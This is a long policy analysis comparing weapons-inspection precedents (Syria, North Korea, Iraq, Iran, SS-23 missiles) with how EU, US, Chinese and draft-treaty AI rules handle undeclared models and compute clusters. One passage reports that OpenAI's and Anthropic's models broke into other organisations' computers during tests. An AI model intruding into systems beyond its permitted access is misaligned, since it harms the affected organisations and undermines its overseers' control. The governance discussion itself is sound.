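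The OPCW gave up a source of pressure by restoring Syria's vote early, while most of the questions were still open, but the pressure was weak. Losing the vote had not made Assad's government cooperate, and the new government had opened the sites before getting the vote back. Keeping the original condition would also have made the new government's rights depend on answering questions that it may never be able to answer, because Assad's officials hid or destroyed some of the records. The drawback is that a government suspended in the future can now ask for the same flexibility, and the OPCW will have to explain why Syria was different.

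The search is far from over. The OPCW expects to need about €12.3 million in additional funding for it in 2027, according to Abdulghany.

### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea's inspection agreement with the IAEA took effect in April 1992. In its first report, North Korea declared about 90 grams of plutonium and said it had separated the material from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant with cloths, sampled the plutonium and the waste, and dated the samples.

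The dating works because one form of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Separating plutonium from spent fuel removes the americium, so a fresh batch starts with almost none. After one year, it contains about 5% as much americium-241 as plutonium-241, and after three years about 16%. Plutonium separated in a single operation should all be the same age. The samples had several different ages, which pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

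This showed that the declaration was wrong, but not how much plutonium was missing. To estimate the amount, the IAEA wanted to examine two sites that it believed held waste from the earlier operations. American satellite photographs showed what looked like efforts to disguise the sites. In February 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection, which North Korea refused, and in March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council.

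A deal with the United States in 1994 froze North Korea's plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal also postponed the inspections that would have settled the original question until much of the reactor construction was complete. It collapsed in 2002, before construction reached that point. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon. The negotiators had chosen to stop further production rather than insist on an account of past production. The freeze kept the plant from producing new plutonium for about eight years, but the missing quantity remains unknown.

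### Iraq's unwitnessed destruction

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave Iraq 15 days to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles, which it then had to give up under international supervision. Iraq declared only some of them. That summer it secretly destroyed much of the rest with no inspectors present, and kept few records. It admitted this in March 1992, but until 1995 it denied having had a biological weapons programme.

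Iraq broke the Council's terms by destroying the weapons in secret, and it then could not prove that they were gone. Missiles were easier to verify because they leave engines and serial numbers behind. Inspectors dug up the remains, compared them with import records and eventually accounted for all but two of the 819 Scud missiles that Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union. Biological agents leave much less to count. Iraq said it had made about 8,500 litres of anthrax and poured it away in 1991, but inspectors calculated that it could have made about three times as much. Soil from the dump site could show that anthrax had been there, but not how much.

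In January 2003 the chief inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that Iraq had produced no convincing evidence that it had destroyed its anthrax, though he didn't claim that the anthrax still existed. The American and British governments treated the gaps in Iraq's account as signs of hidden weapons and invaded in March. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for the coalition afterwards, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, apart from a small number of old munitions.

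Iraq's lack of records proving it had destroyed its banned weapons made the case for war much harder to rebut. Better records might still not have prevented the war, because Iraq had deceived inspectors for years and the US government had other reasons for wanting Saddam Hussein gone.

A developer that quietly deleted an undeclared model would find it even harder to prove the destruction than Iraq did, since Iraq could at least show inspectors broken engines. An empty disk doesn't show which file was on it, and even a witness to the deletion can't rule out another copy. The developer would do better to leave the model in place, restrict access to it and call the authority. It could then delete the weights in front of an inspector and keep the training logs and a cryptographic hash, which is a short code calculated from the file that identifies it without revealing its contents.

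### Iran's undeclared sites

In 2018 Israel's prime minister publicly said that a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran, was a secret nuclear store. When IAEA inspectors took samples there the following year, they found particles of processed uranium. They later found such particles at two other sites that Iran had never declared. Much of the activity seemed to date from a programme that Iran had ended in the early 2000s, so the inspectors mainly asked Iran to explain the traces and say where the material was now. Iran never gave answers that satisfied them on every site.

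On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. A later IAEA report, published in Persian by the Iranian news site Tabnak as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*, summarises the resolution and gives the grounds as Iran's many failures since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material and activities. The Board objected more to years of inadequate answers than to the amount of uranium.

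Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. Israel had prepared its attack long before the vote, so the bombing was not a penalty under the treaty, but it completely changed the inspections. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of June, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation, which the IAEA says no state may do. The two sides agreed on new procedures in Cairo in September. Iran declared them void on 20 November, the day the Board adopted another resolution.

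A second war began in February 2026. In September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The referral came fifteen months after the finding of non-compliance, and the IAEA's statute sets no deadline for one.

By November 2026 the original dispute had become minor. Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% before the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, and inspectors have been unable to check on it since. Iran has also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, but the IAEA still doesn't know exactly where it is or whether it holds nuclear material. The agency had planned to visit the plant on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing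 began.

The IAEA says it can't rule out diversion, which is different from having evidence of it. In a note published by Mehr News Agency, in *ايران*, Iran's mission in Vienna argued that its inspection agreement has no provisions for wartime, that the attacks caused the present situation, and that the IAEA had reopened questions it had already settled. The wartime argument has some force, because inspectors can't safely visit a site that may be bombed, but it doesn't explain the six years of incomplete answers before June 2025.

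### Why some states were treated more leniently

| Case | Undeclared item | When the holder reported it | Response to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | About 16 tonnes of chemical agent | Within months of finding it | Help with destruction, no penalty |
| United States | Six vials of smallpox virus | Within days of finding them | No penalty |
| South Korea | Less than a gram each of plutonium and enriched uranium | 4 and 22 years after the experiments | "Serious concern", no finding of non-compliance |
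| Libya after Gaddafi | Several hundred mustard shells and other munitions | Within weeks of taking power | Help with destruction, no penalty |
| Syria under Assad | Sarin, munitions and facilities, in unknown amounts | Never in full | Loss of voting rights |
| Syria after Assad | 79 munitions by its own count, a production facility and chemicals | About six weeks after the main find | Voting rights restored |
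| North Korea | Unknown amount of plutonium | Never | Finding of non-compliance, then a negotiated freeze |
| Iraq | Missiles, chemical and biological weapons | From 1992 to 1995, after destroying most of them | Continued sanctions, later an invasion |
| Iran | Uranium traces at three sites | Never to the IAEA's satisfaction | Finding of non-compliance, referral to the Security Council |

Quantity explains little of this. Albania had tonnes of mustard agent and was not penalized, while the Iranian dispute began with particles. The Board has not treated quantity consistently even within nuclear safeguards. In 1992 Romania's new government disclosed that scientists under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu had separated about 0.1 grams of plutonium, and the Board treated this as non-compliance. South Korea had separated about seven times as much. The Board cited the small quantities when it did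 not find South Korea non-compliant, but quantity can't have been the deciding factor, because Romania had separated less.

Prompt reporting fits the cases better, though South Korea is again the exception. It disclosed its plutonium experiment decades later, and only when a new agreement required it to. But like the other states that were treated leniently, it cooperated once the matter was known, giving inspectors access and a consistent account. North Korea refused access, Assad's government let its 90-day deadline pass, and Iraq changed its account several times. These cases suggest that how a state behaves after the discovery matters more than how quickly it reports. For a developer, that would mean providing the logs and access to the staff who ran the job, as well as reporting promptly.

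Intent to conceal mattered less than might be expected, because the people who had hidden the weapons were often no longer in power. Gaddafi and Assad hid weapons deliberately, but the governments that replaced them could disclose the weapons without admitting any fault of their own. Syria comes closest to a controlled comparison, because the state and its treaty obligations stayed the same when the government changed. The evidence of concealment grew stronger after 2024, yet Syria was treated more leniently. The comparison is imperfect because the 2021 sanction was a response to chemical attacks as well as to an incomplete declaration, and the new government differed from Assad's in its foreign relations as well as its openness.

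Political alignment fits the outcomes about as well as cooperation does. South Korea is an American ally, Albania was trying to join NATO, and the smallpox vials belonged to the US government. North Korea, Iraq, Iran and Assad's Syria were American adversaries. The bodies that decide these cases are made up of governments that vote with their interests in mind, and the 2021 split over Syria followed familiar political divisions. Iran understandably regards the process as political. There are too few cases to separate the two explanations cleanly, especially since friendly states also tended to be the cooperative ones.

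Libya's nuclear programme gives some reason to think that cooperation itself leads to milder treatment. Gaddafi was still on poor terms with the United States when he gave up a secret nuclear weapons programme in December 2003, although he was trying to repair relations. The IAEA Board found Libya in non-compliance the following March, but it praised the disclosure and informed the Security Council without asking for any action. It had handled Romania's much smaller case similarly. A finding of non-compliance can therefore have very mild consequences, so an authority could record a breach honestly without deterring the next state from coming forward.

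These cases can't show whether lenient treatment leads more states to report, because they include only items that became known. A state that found an old stock and kept it, or secretly destroyed it as Iraq did, would normally leave no record. Iraq's destruction became known because inspectors were already in the country with unusually wide powers.

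## What AI laws and draft AI treaties say about undeclared models and compute

The main AI laws have no equivalent of the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule on weapons found after a declaration. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because the European Commission can act on a large model that its developer didn't report. California and New York require safety documents from large developers, and China keeps a register of public AI services. None of these laws requires a developer to list its clusters, so a developer with a forgotten or hidden cluster breaks none of them until the cluster produces a model that one of them covers. The most direct rule on late discoveries is in a draft treaty that no government has adopted.

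### The EU's two-week deadline

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as having "systemic risk". Developers must test these models for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong to this class once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP.

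Article 52, in the text that the European Commission published after amendments in July 2026, gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission, starting from the day the model meets the condition or the day it becomes known that it will. The notification must include the compute estimate and the method behind it, according to the trade news site PPC Land.

The notification period can start when the developer learns that its model will pass the threshold, so the deadline depends on what the developer planned. The model from the first section used 9 × 10^24 FLOP in its first 105 days and another 3 × 10^24 in 35 days of reinforcement learning. If the developer had planned both stages from the start, it knew before training began that the total would pass the threshold, and the notification was due by day 14 at the latest. If it chose reinforcement learning only when the first stage ended,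 it had until day 119. If it never calculated the total, the deadline was day 131, because the model crossed the threshold on about day 117. A notification sent on day 140 would be nine days late in the last case and more than four months late in the first.

A large developer would struggle to argue that nobody knew. According to Recital 112 in the Act's explanatory preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, training takes considerable planning and developers allocate compute in advance. This reasoning is weaker for later stages, where a different team may have its own budget.

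A developer can also dispute how compute is counted, because the European Commission's guidelines on what to include, such as discarded synthetic data, aren't legally binding. The *General FAQ* says the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Court could therefore agree with a developer that counted differently and stayed under 10^25 FLOP.

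### What the Commission can do about a model it was not told about

If the Commission learns of a systemic-risk model that it wasn't notified of, it can designate the model on its own initiative. Designation confirms the status and duties that a notification would have brought, and isn't a penalty. The Commission can base the decision on the model's capabilities and how widely it is used, so it doesn't have to prove how much compute went into training, which the weights alone don't show.

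The procedure gives developers a modest reason to notify on time. A developer that does can argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. Once the Commission has designated a model, the developer must wait six months to request a reassessment and must give reasons that have arisen since the designation.

The European Commission may hear about an undeclared model from its scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel can alert the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, when it suspects that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must include a point of contact for the developer, so the panel must already know whose model it is. Companies that build products on someone else's model can also complain through a Commission channel that opened in July 2026. That channel covers breaches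 of Articles 53 to 55, but the duty to notify is in Article 52, so a complaint would have to be about the duties that the developer neglected as a result of not notifying.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the AI Office's three powers over developers as steps in a sequence. The first is to request documents and information under Article 91. A developer remains fully responsible for an incomplete or misleading answer, even if its lawyers sent it.

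If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. The developer may have to give as much access as its own employees have, including to the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The rules on access are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which has been in force since 10 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. The Commission can also make the developer switch off its logging, so that the company can't watch the tests.

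As a last step, the Commission can request under Article 93 that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The article doesn't mention deleting the weights, so a developer that withdrew an undeclared model from the EU could keep it and still offer it elsewhere.

All three powers in Articles 91 to 93 start from a model that the Commission already knows about. The Commission can ask a developer whether it has trained any other models and fine it for a false answer, but these articles don't let it inspect the developer's premises, including data centres, or interview people there. The AI Office can do both for some AI systems, meaning finished products rather than the models inside them, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

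Two provisions of the 2026 regulation would help after a late discovery. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings if the evidence suggests a breach at first sight. This resembles the chemical treaty's duty to secure a find, but applies only once the Commission orders it. The Commission can also reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. It could do so if a developer had persuaded it that all the developer's models were below the threshold and an undeclared one then came to light.

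### What an omission costs in the EU

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. The maximum is €15 million only for companies with a turnover of €500 million or less.

The Commission can fine a developer only if it finds that the developer acted "intentionally or negligently". A developer that took proper care and still got its estimate wrong shouldn't be fined. A careless developer faces the same maximum fine as one that lied, but the difference can still affect the amount, because the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. It must also take account of the developer's commitments, including those made under the industry code of practice.

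Article 101 doesn't guarantee a lower fine to a developer that reports its own omission. The developer still has some reason to report early, because the fine depends partly on how long the infringement lasted and because of how the time limit works. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, but for continuing conduct the five years begin only when the conduct ends. A missing notification would probably count as continuing for as long as it was missing, so the five years wouldn't begin while the developer stayed silent. A developer that should have notified a model in January 2027 and did so in January 2030 could then face a fine until January 2035. Each step in an investigation restarts the five years, up to a total of ten.

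### Models that a developer never releases

The Act is least clear about models that a company keeps for internal use. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, explains that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market and excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. Yet the Commission, in describing its enforcement powers, says it expects developers to notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. These positions are consistent if the developer intends to release the model in the EU. A developer that plans to keep the model for its own staff may not have to notify the Commission.

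Recital 97 of the Act is ambiguous about models that a company uses only internally. It exempts a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights, but then states that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations. On a strict reading, the second statement overrides the exemption, and a developer that used an unreleased model above 10^25 FLOP to write all its software would have to report it. On a looser reading, such a model never reached the market, so the Act doesn't apply.

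Under the looser reading, a developer that missed its deadline could easily excuse itself by claiming that it had meant to keep the model internal and had only recently decided to release it. The Commission would then need evidence of the company's plans, such as launch schedules or customer contracts, as well as its training logs.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. PPC Land reports that it must wait until August 2027 to enforce them for models that were on the market before August 2025, so it can't yet fine a developer for failing to notify it of an older model. The Commission prefers to start with an informal "technical compliance dialogue" and keep its formal powers in reserve.

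The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The later date may be when the requests were announced, since Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, posted about them that weekend, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

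One set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. Neither was mainly a search for models missing from the Commission's records. But Mätzler adds that the AI Office expects developers to have checked by now whether their models meet the systemic-risk criteria, which would make it less convincing for them to claim ignorance later.

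The Commission's statements became tougher in September, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a spokesman as saying on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw "or even recall" models in extreme cases. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents there had been and how they had changed their safety practices.

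These inquiries concerned known companies and incidents already in the news. Uuk also reports on an open letter in which The Future Society and other campaign groups urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check developers' claims about compute, because the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups want stricter enforcement generally, but the text of the Act supports them on this point. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that used 1.2 × 10^25 is in effect claiming to the Commission that most of the rules don't apply to it.

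### California and New York

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases such a model. Large developers must also publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks.

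SB 53 deals more directly than the EU's AI Act with models that developers use internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish these assessments, but the California Legislature made the summaries confidential, and the bill's text exempts them from public records requests. Outsiders therefore can't check the summaries against what they know about a company to spot a missing model.

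The duty also covers assessments rather than models, so a developer that never assessed an internal model has nothing to summarise, and the state may never learn that the model exists. The developer might be breaching its own framework, which has to cover risks from internal use, but someone would have to find out about the model to notice the breach.

A large developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement or breaks its own framework, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The maximum is $1 million per violation. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, legislators cut it from $10 million and, in the same round of changes, exempted false or misleading statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption covers statements about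 catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. It doesn't cover missing documents, and the law has no grace period for late ones.

The maximum penalty for one violation is less than 1% of the cost of the smallest training run that SB 53 covers. An H100 running at half its peak speed would need about 56 million hours to perform the 10^26 FLOP in such a run, which would cost about $110 million if the chip rents for $2 an hour. A company might worry more about damage to its reputation.

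New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers much the same companies. If a large developer fails to submit required reports or makes false statements, the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Registration lets the state identify which companies to supervise, but a registered company can still leave a model out of its reports.

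### The federal order of 2023

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the US Commerce Department about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and required anyone with a very large computing cluster to report its location and total capacity. In 2024 the department proposed a permanent regulation that would have required quarterly reports on both, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the regulation.

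The order set the cluster threshold at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second within one data centre, or about 100,000 H100s. Few clusters were that large in 2023. A company with 2,000 undeclared chips would have been below the threshold, and so would a company with 150,000 chips split evenly between two sites.

### China's register

China regulates services more than models. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm if it offers the public in mainland China a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. This covers most general chatbots. The rules exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there, so a model kept inside a company or laboratory doesn't have to be registered, however much compute it took to train.

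The registration procedure comes from China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. Companies have ten working days after launching a service to register it, and ten working days to report any later change, but in practice regulators have expected them to register large language models before launch.

China's registration rules treat a company that fails to register differently from one that registers dishonestly. Regulators first warn a company that hasn't registered and give it a deadline to do so. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend updates to the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, roughly $1,400 to $14,000. A company that registered by hiding facts or submitting false material loses its registration, and can face the same fine if the case is serious. The fines are trivial for a large company, but losing a registration could keep its product off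 the Chinese market.

### A draft treaty with a rule on late discoveries

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, requires approval for training runs above 10^22 FLOP and bans those above 10^24. Under Article IV(2)(g), a state that discovers a run above these thresholds must report it to the treaty's technical body and halt it. The run can resume only with approval.

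This closely follows the chemical treaty's procedure. The duty begins with the discovery, whatever the developer intended. The draft calls for halting instead of securing, and for approval instead of destruction, at least for runs between the two thresholds, which the authorities could have allowed if the developer had asked beforehand. Training above 10^24 FLOP is banned, so approval would make sense only if the members first raised the threshold, as the draft allows.

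Developers save copies of the weights at intervals during training, in case the hardware fails. If a state halts a run at 9 × 10^23 FLOP, the developer may still have a working model trained with 90% of the maximum permitted compute. The duty to halt doesn't cover the saved copies, so the state would also need to find and secure them.

Article V requires each state to submit a register of its chip clusters within 120 days and update it every 90 days. An owner who found a forgotten cluster just after an update, and waited until the next one to report it, could use it for almost three months. In that time, 2,000 H100s could perform nearly eight times the banned amount of training.

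The same article provides for supervised destruction of chips, which would help prevent disputes like the one over the weapons Iraq destroyed in secret.

Articles X to XII deal with inspections, disputes and enforcement. States can follow up a suspicion with challenge inspections, intelligence, power monitoring and whistleblower reports. The coalition can respond to dangerous development with sanctions and visa bans and, if necessary, disrupt the project. These measures seem designed for a state that is trying to build superintelligence. A government that found a miscounted run on its territory, reported it and halted it would presumably face nothing worse than the halt.

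Judging whether an omission was innocent would be partly political. The United States and China, where most frontier AI development takes place, would be the first members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement. Either could therefore help judge its own omission. The arrangement has a practical justification, because neither country is likely to join a treaty that lets others decide such questions without it. But the weapons cases suggest that governments would judge an ambiguous omission more leniently when an ally had made it.

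The draft also lets people keep using existing AI, which makes it harder to tell whether a finished model breaks the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both above the level at which the treaty would ban new training. An inspector who found an unfamiliar model of similar size would have to establish when it was trained, because it could be lawful if it predated the treaty.

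### One undeclared model under each rule

The table applies these rules to the 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP model and the 2,000-chip cluster that trained it.

| Rule | The model, if the developer releases it | The model, if the developer keeps it internal | The cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developer must notify the Commission | Unclear | Not covered |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Below the threshold | Below the threshold | Not covered |
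| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | Below the threshold | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |
| China's registration rules | Developer must register a public service in mainland China that could influence opinion | Not covered | Not covered |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Training it is banned | Training it is banned | State must register it |

This developer could hide the entire cluster and, if it never released the model, quite possibly break no current AI law. The gap isn't necessarily a mistake, because legislators in Brussels and California were mainly regulating products and their risks to the public, and a register of clusters would have covered many companies that never train a large model. But an authority can't treat an undeclared cluster as a breach in itself, as it could under a treaty. It would have to find out what the cluster had trained and then show that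 some rule covered the result.

### Honest omissions and concealment

The draft treaty requires a state to report and halt a run whether the developer hid it or miscounted. Fault matters more under the laws of the EU, California and China. The EU excuses a developer that was neither careless nor dishonest. California excuses a false statement if it was honest and reasonable, but does not excuse a missing document. China gives an unregistered company a chance to register before fining it, and cancels any registration obtained by deception.

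In the EU and California, the developer's state of mind affects only the penalty. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has to meet the EU AI Act's requirements even if its developer miscounted the compute in good faith, and in California a developer that is late with a transparency report still has to publish it. As under the weapons treaties, the regulator can therefore act on the item before anyone has decided who is to blame, for example by demanding safety tests.

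The laws offer much less certainty to a developer that discovers its own mistake. Suppose an engineer at a company with a turnover of €10 billion notices in 2028 that a model released the year before had passed the EU's threshold. The company should notify the Commission at once. If it does, it risks a fine of up to €300 million, and the Act doesn't specify how much reporting the mistake will reduce the fine. If it says nothing, an omission that may have been negligent becomes intentional, but the maximum fine stays the same. The company's lawyers would have to weigh the consequences of admitting the mistake against the chance that someone outside the company would find it by redoing the calculation.

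## Which state and which company must answer for the discovery

An undeclared cluster can be located in one country, belong to a company from another and train models for a customer in a third. Each of the three governments could claim authority over it, or leave the matter to the other two. A rule on late discoveries must therefore specify which state answers to the other treaty members and which company answers to that state.

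### Grounds for claiming authority

The state where the chips are located has the most direct claim. Only its officials can lawfully enter the building, seal the doors or cut the power. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) adds that a host government may be able to make a company disclose data or change how it runs a site. But the host may know very little about the work, because a customer abroad can train a model and download the weights remotely while the host sees only how much power the site uses.

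The home state of the company that owns the chips can order it to hand over contracts and usage records, wherever the chips are. If a developer rents the chips, its home state has a claim based on control, because the developer chooses what to train and keeps the weights. Brookings treats ownership and operational control as separate matters, and in cloud computing they usually belong to different companies.

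A state can also regulate any model that a developer offers to its residents, even if the chips and the developer are elsewhere. A state that licenses chip exports can attach conditions that still apply after the sale.

### How the chemical treaty combines them

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes a state responsible on any one of several grounds. Under Article I, a state must destroy the chemical weapons it "owns or possesses" and any located in a place under its "jurisdiction or control" (*Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*, printed in Latvia's official gazette, Latvijas Vēstnesis, 1996). A state that stores shells with an ally is responsible as their owner. A state whose army has captured a depot is responsible for the enemy's shells inside it because it controls the place.

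Two states can therefore be responsible for the same stock, and the treaty partly divides the work between them. If one state keeps its weapons at a base it runs on another's territory, the owner declares the full inventory and the host only reports that the weapons are there. The host must make "the fullest efforts" to have them removed within a year of joining the treaty. If those efforts fail, it can ask the OPCW and other members to help destroy the weapons.

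The wording "owns or possesses" would leave a gap in an AI treaty. It refers to the state itself, which suits weapons that armies hold, but companies own most AI chips. If a company had an undeclared cluster abroad, its home state would neither own nor possess it, so only the host state would be bound. Article VII of the convention narrows the gap by requiring each member to apply its criminal law to its nationals abroad, but that duty covers individuals, not companies. An AI treaty would need to make each state explicitly responsible for clusters that its companies own or rent abroad.

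### Japan's abandoned weapons in China

Under a separate rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state must destroy any chemical weapons it abandoned on another state's territory after 1 January 1925 without that state's consent. The main case is Japan, whose army left large numbers of chemical shells in China at the end of the Second World War. In *Japan's Efforts and Progress on the Destruction of Abandoned Chemical Weapons* (2023), Japan accepts that it must provide "all necessary financial, technical, expert, facility as well as other resources". Under the plan published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China is to provide "appropriate cooperation".

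The original deadline was 2007. Rappler reported that it was moved to 2012 and then postponed again, and by November 2025 China counted four postponements. The current plan dates from October 2022. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it gives Japan until the end of 2027 to finish destroying the weapons at Haerbaling, a large burial site in Jilin province. That deadline covers only weapons declared to the OPCW by the end of 2022. At another site, Liaoyuan, destruction was to start in early 2026 and finish "as early as possible".

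By the end of February 2026, Japan had declared 183,133 items and destroyed 149,378 of them, or about 82% (Government of Japan, 2026). The total has grown because crews keep finding more. The OPCW (2017) reported that about 56,000 items had been found at more than 90 locations, and estimated that another 330,000 lay buried at Haerbaling. Unless that estimate was far too high, many are still in the ground.

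China blames Japan for the delays. *China urges Japan to speed up disposal of abandoned chemical weapons*, published by the Gansu provincial government, reports that the head of China's delegation to the OPCW's 2025 conference cited "insufficient attention" and that Japan's spending on the project had fallen by 6.8% that year. The two governments disagree about speed, but they have agreed since at least 1999 on who has to pay, so the work has continued through long periods of poor relations.

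A similar rule would suit a developer that leaves copies of a prohibited model on machines it no longer rents. The developer would pay for the examination and deletion, and the host would give access. Proving who left the model could be harder than proving who left a shell, because a shell's design and markings usually identify the army that made it, and a file of weights may not identify its developer. The convention lets a host state ask the OPCW and other members for help if it can't identify the state responsible, but the weapons stay on its territory in the meantime.

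### The SS-23 missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union declared and destroyed 239 missiles of a type that NATO called the SS-23. In March 1990, after a German newspaper report, East Germany admitted that it had 24 more, according to the Los Angeles Times' *E. Germany Admits It Has Missiles Banned by Treaty* (1990). Soviet officials then confirmed that the Soviet Union had also sent missiles to Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. Early counts varied widely, but the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997) gives 24 for each of the three countries, or 72 in all.

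Whether the Soviet Union had broken the INF Treaty depended on who owned the missiles. Richter explains in *Implementing the INF-Treaty* that the treaty bound only the two superpowers and covered only their own weapons. The treaty listed 107 missiles of the SS-23 and a related type that Soviet troops had deployed in East Germany, but it did not cover identical missiles that belonged to the East German army.

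The date of the transfer mattered for the same reason. Moscow said it had sold or given the missiles away before signing, and so had no duty to destroy or even report them. If it had transferred them after the treaty took effect in June 1988, they would have been Soviet missiles missing from the Soviet declaration. US officials thought this account was probably accurate but still accused Moscow of "bad faith", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Czechoslovakia Confirms It May Possess Banned SS-23s* (1990). Hyde (1990), a senior Republican on the House intelligence committee, was more critical in *The SS-23 Issue*. He conceded that a transfer before signature was technically no violation, but pointed out that American intelligence had known too little about the missiles to check the date.

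The Soviet position was awkward because Moscow had taken the opposite view of West Germany's Pershing 1A missiles. The United States had argued that those missiles belonged to West Germany and couldn't be part of a deal between the superpowers. Moscow still wanted them eliminated, and the treaty became possible only after Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to scrap them.

No treaty duty ever applied to the 72 missiles. East Germany voluntarily began destroying its share. In 1997 Bulgaria and Slovakia each still had fewer than ten and were resisting American requests to destroy them, citing cost, the environment and national security. The last of the allies' missiles were gone by 2002, twelve years after the discovery, and nobody verified their destruction under the INF Treaty.

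A developer could use the same loophole by selling a cluster or handing over a set of weights just before a treaty took effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention guards against this by requiring each member to declare any chemical weapons it has transferred or received since 1 January 1946, about half a century before the convention took effect. A similar rule in the INF Treaty would have required Moscow to list the missiles it had given away.

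### Where the model is offered

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based or trained the model. A developer based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before doing so. Under Article 54, the representative checks that the developer has drawn up the required documents, keeps copies for ten years and answers requests from the AI Office. A representative that believes the developer is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office why.

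That last duty could expose an undeclared model, since a representative might notice that the compute figures are inconsistent. But representatives see mainly what the developer shows them. The fines for model developers also don't apply to their representatives, and a developer with no assets in Europe could withdraw from the market without paying. The owner of the cluster has no duties under these provisions unless it is also the developer.

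### Export law that stays with the chips

US export controls apply to the chips themselves, so they continue after the first sale. A company in Malaysia may need a US licence to send controlled chips on to another country. The controls cover Nvidia's chips even though TSMC makes them in Taiwan, because the United States also claims authority over some goods made abroad with its technology.

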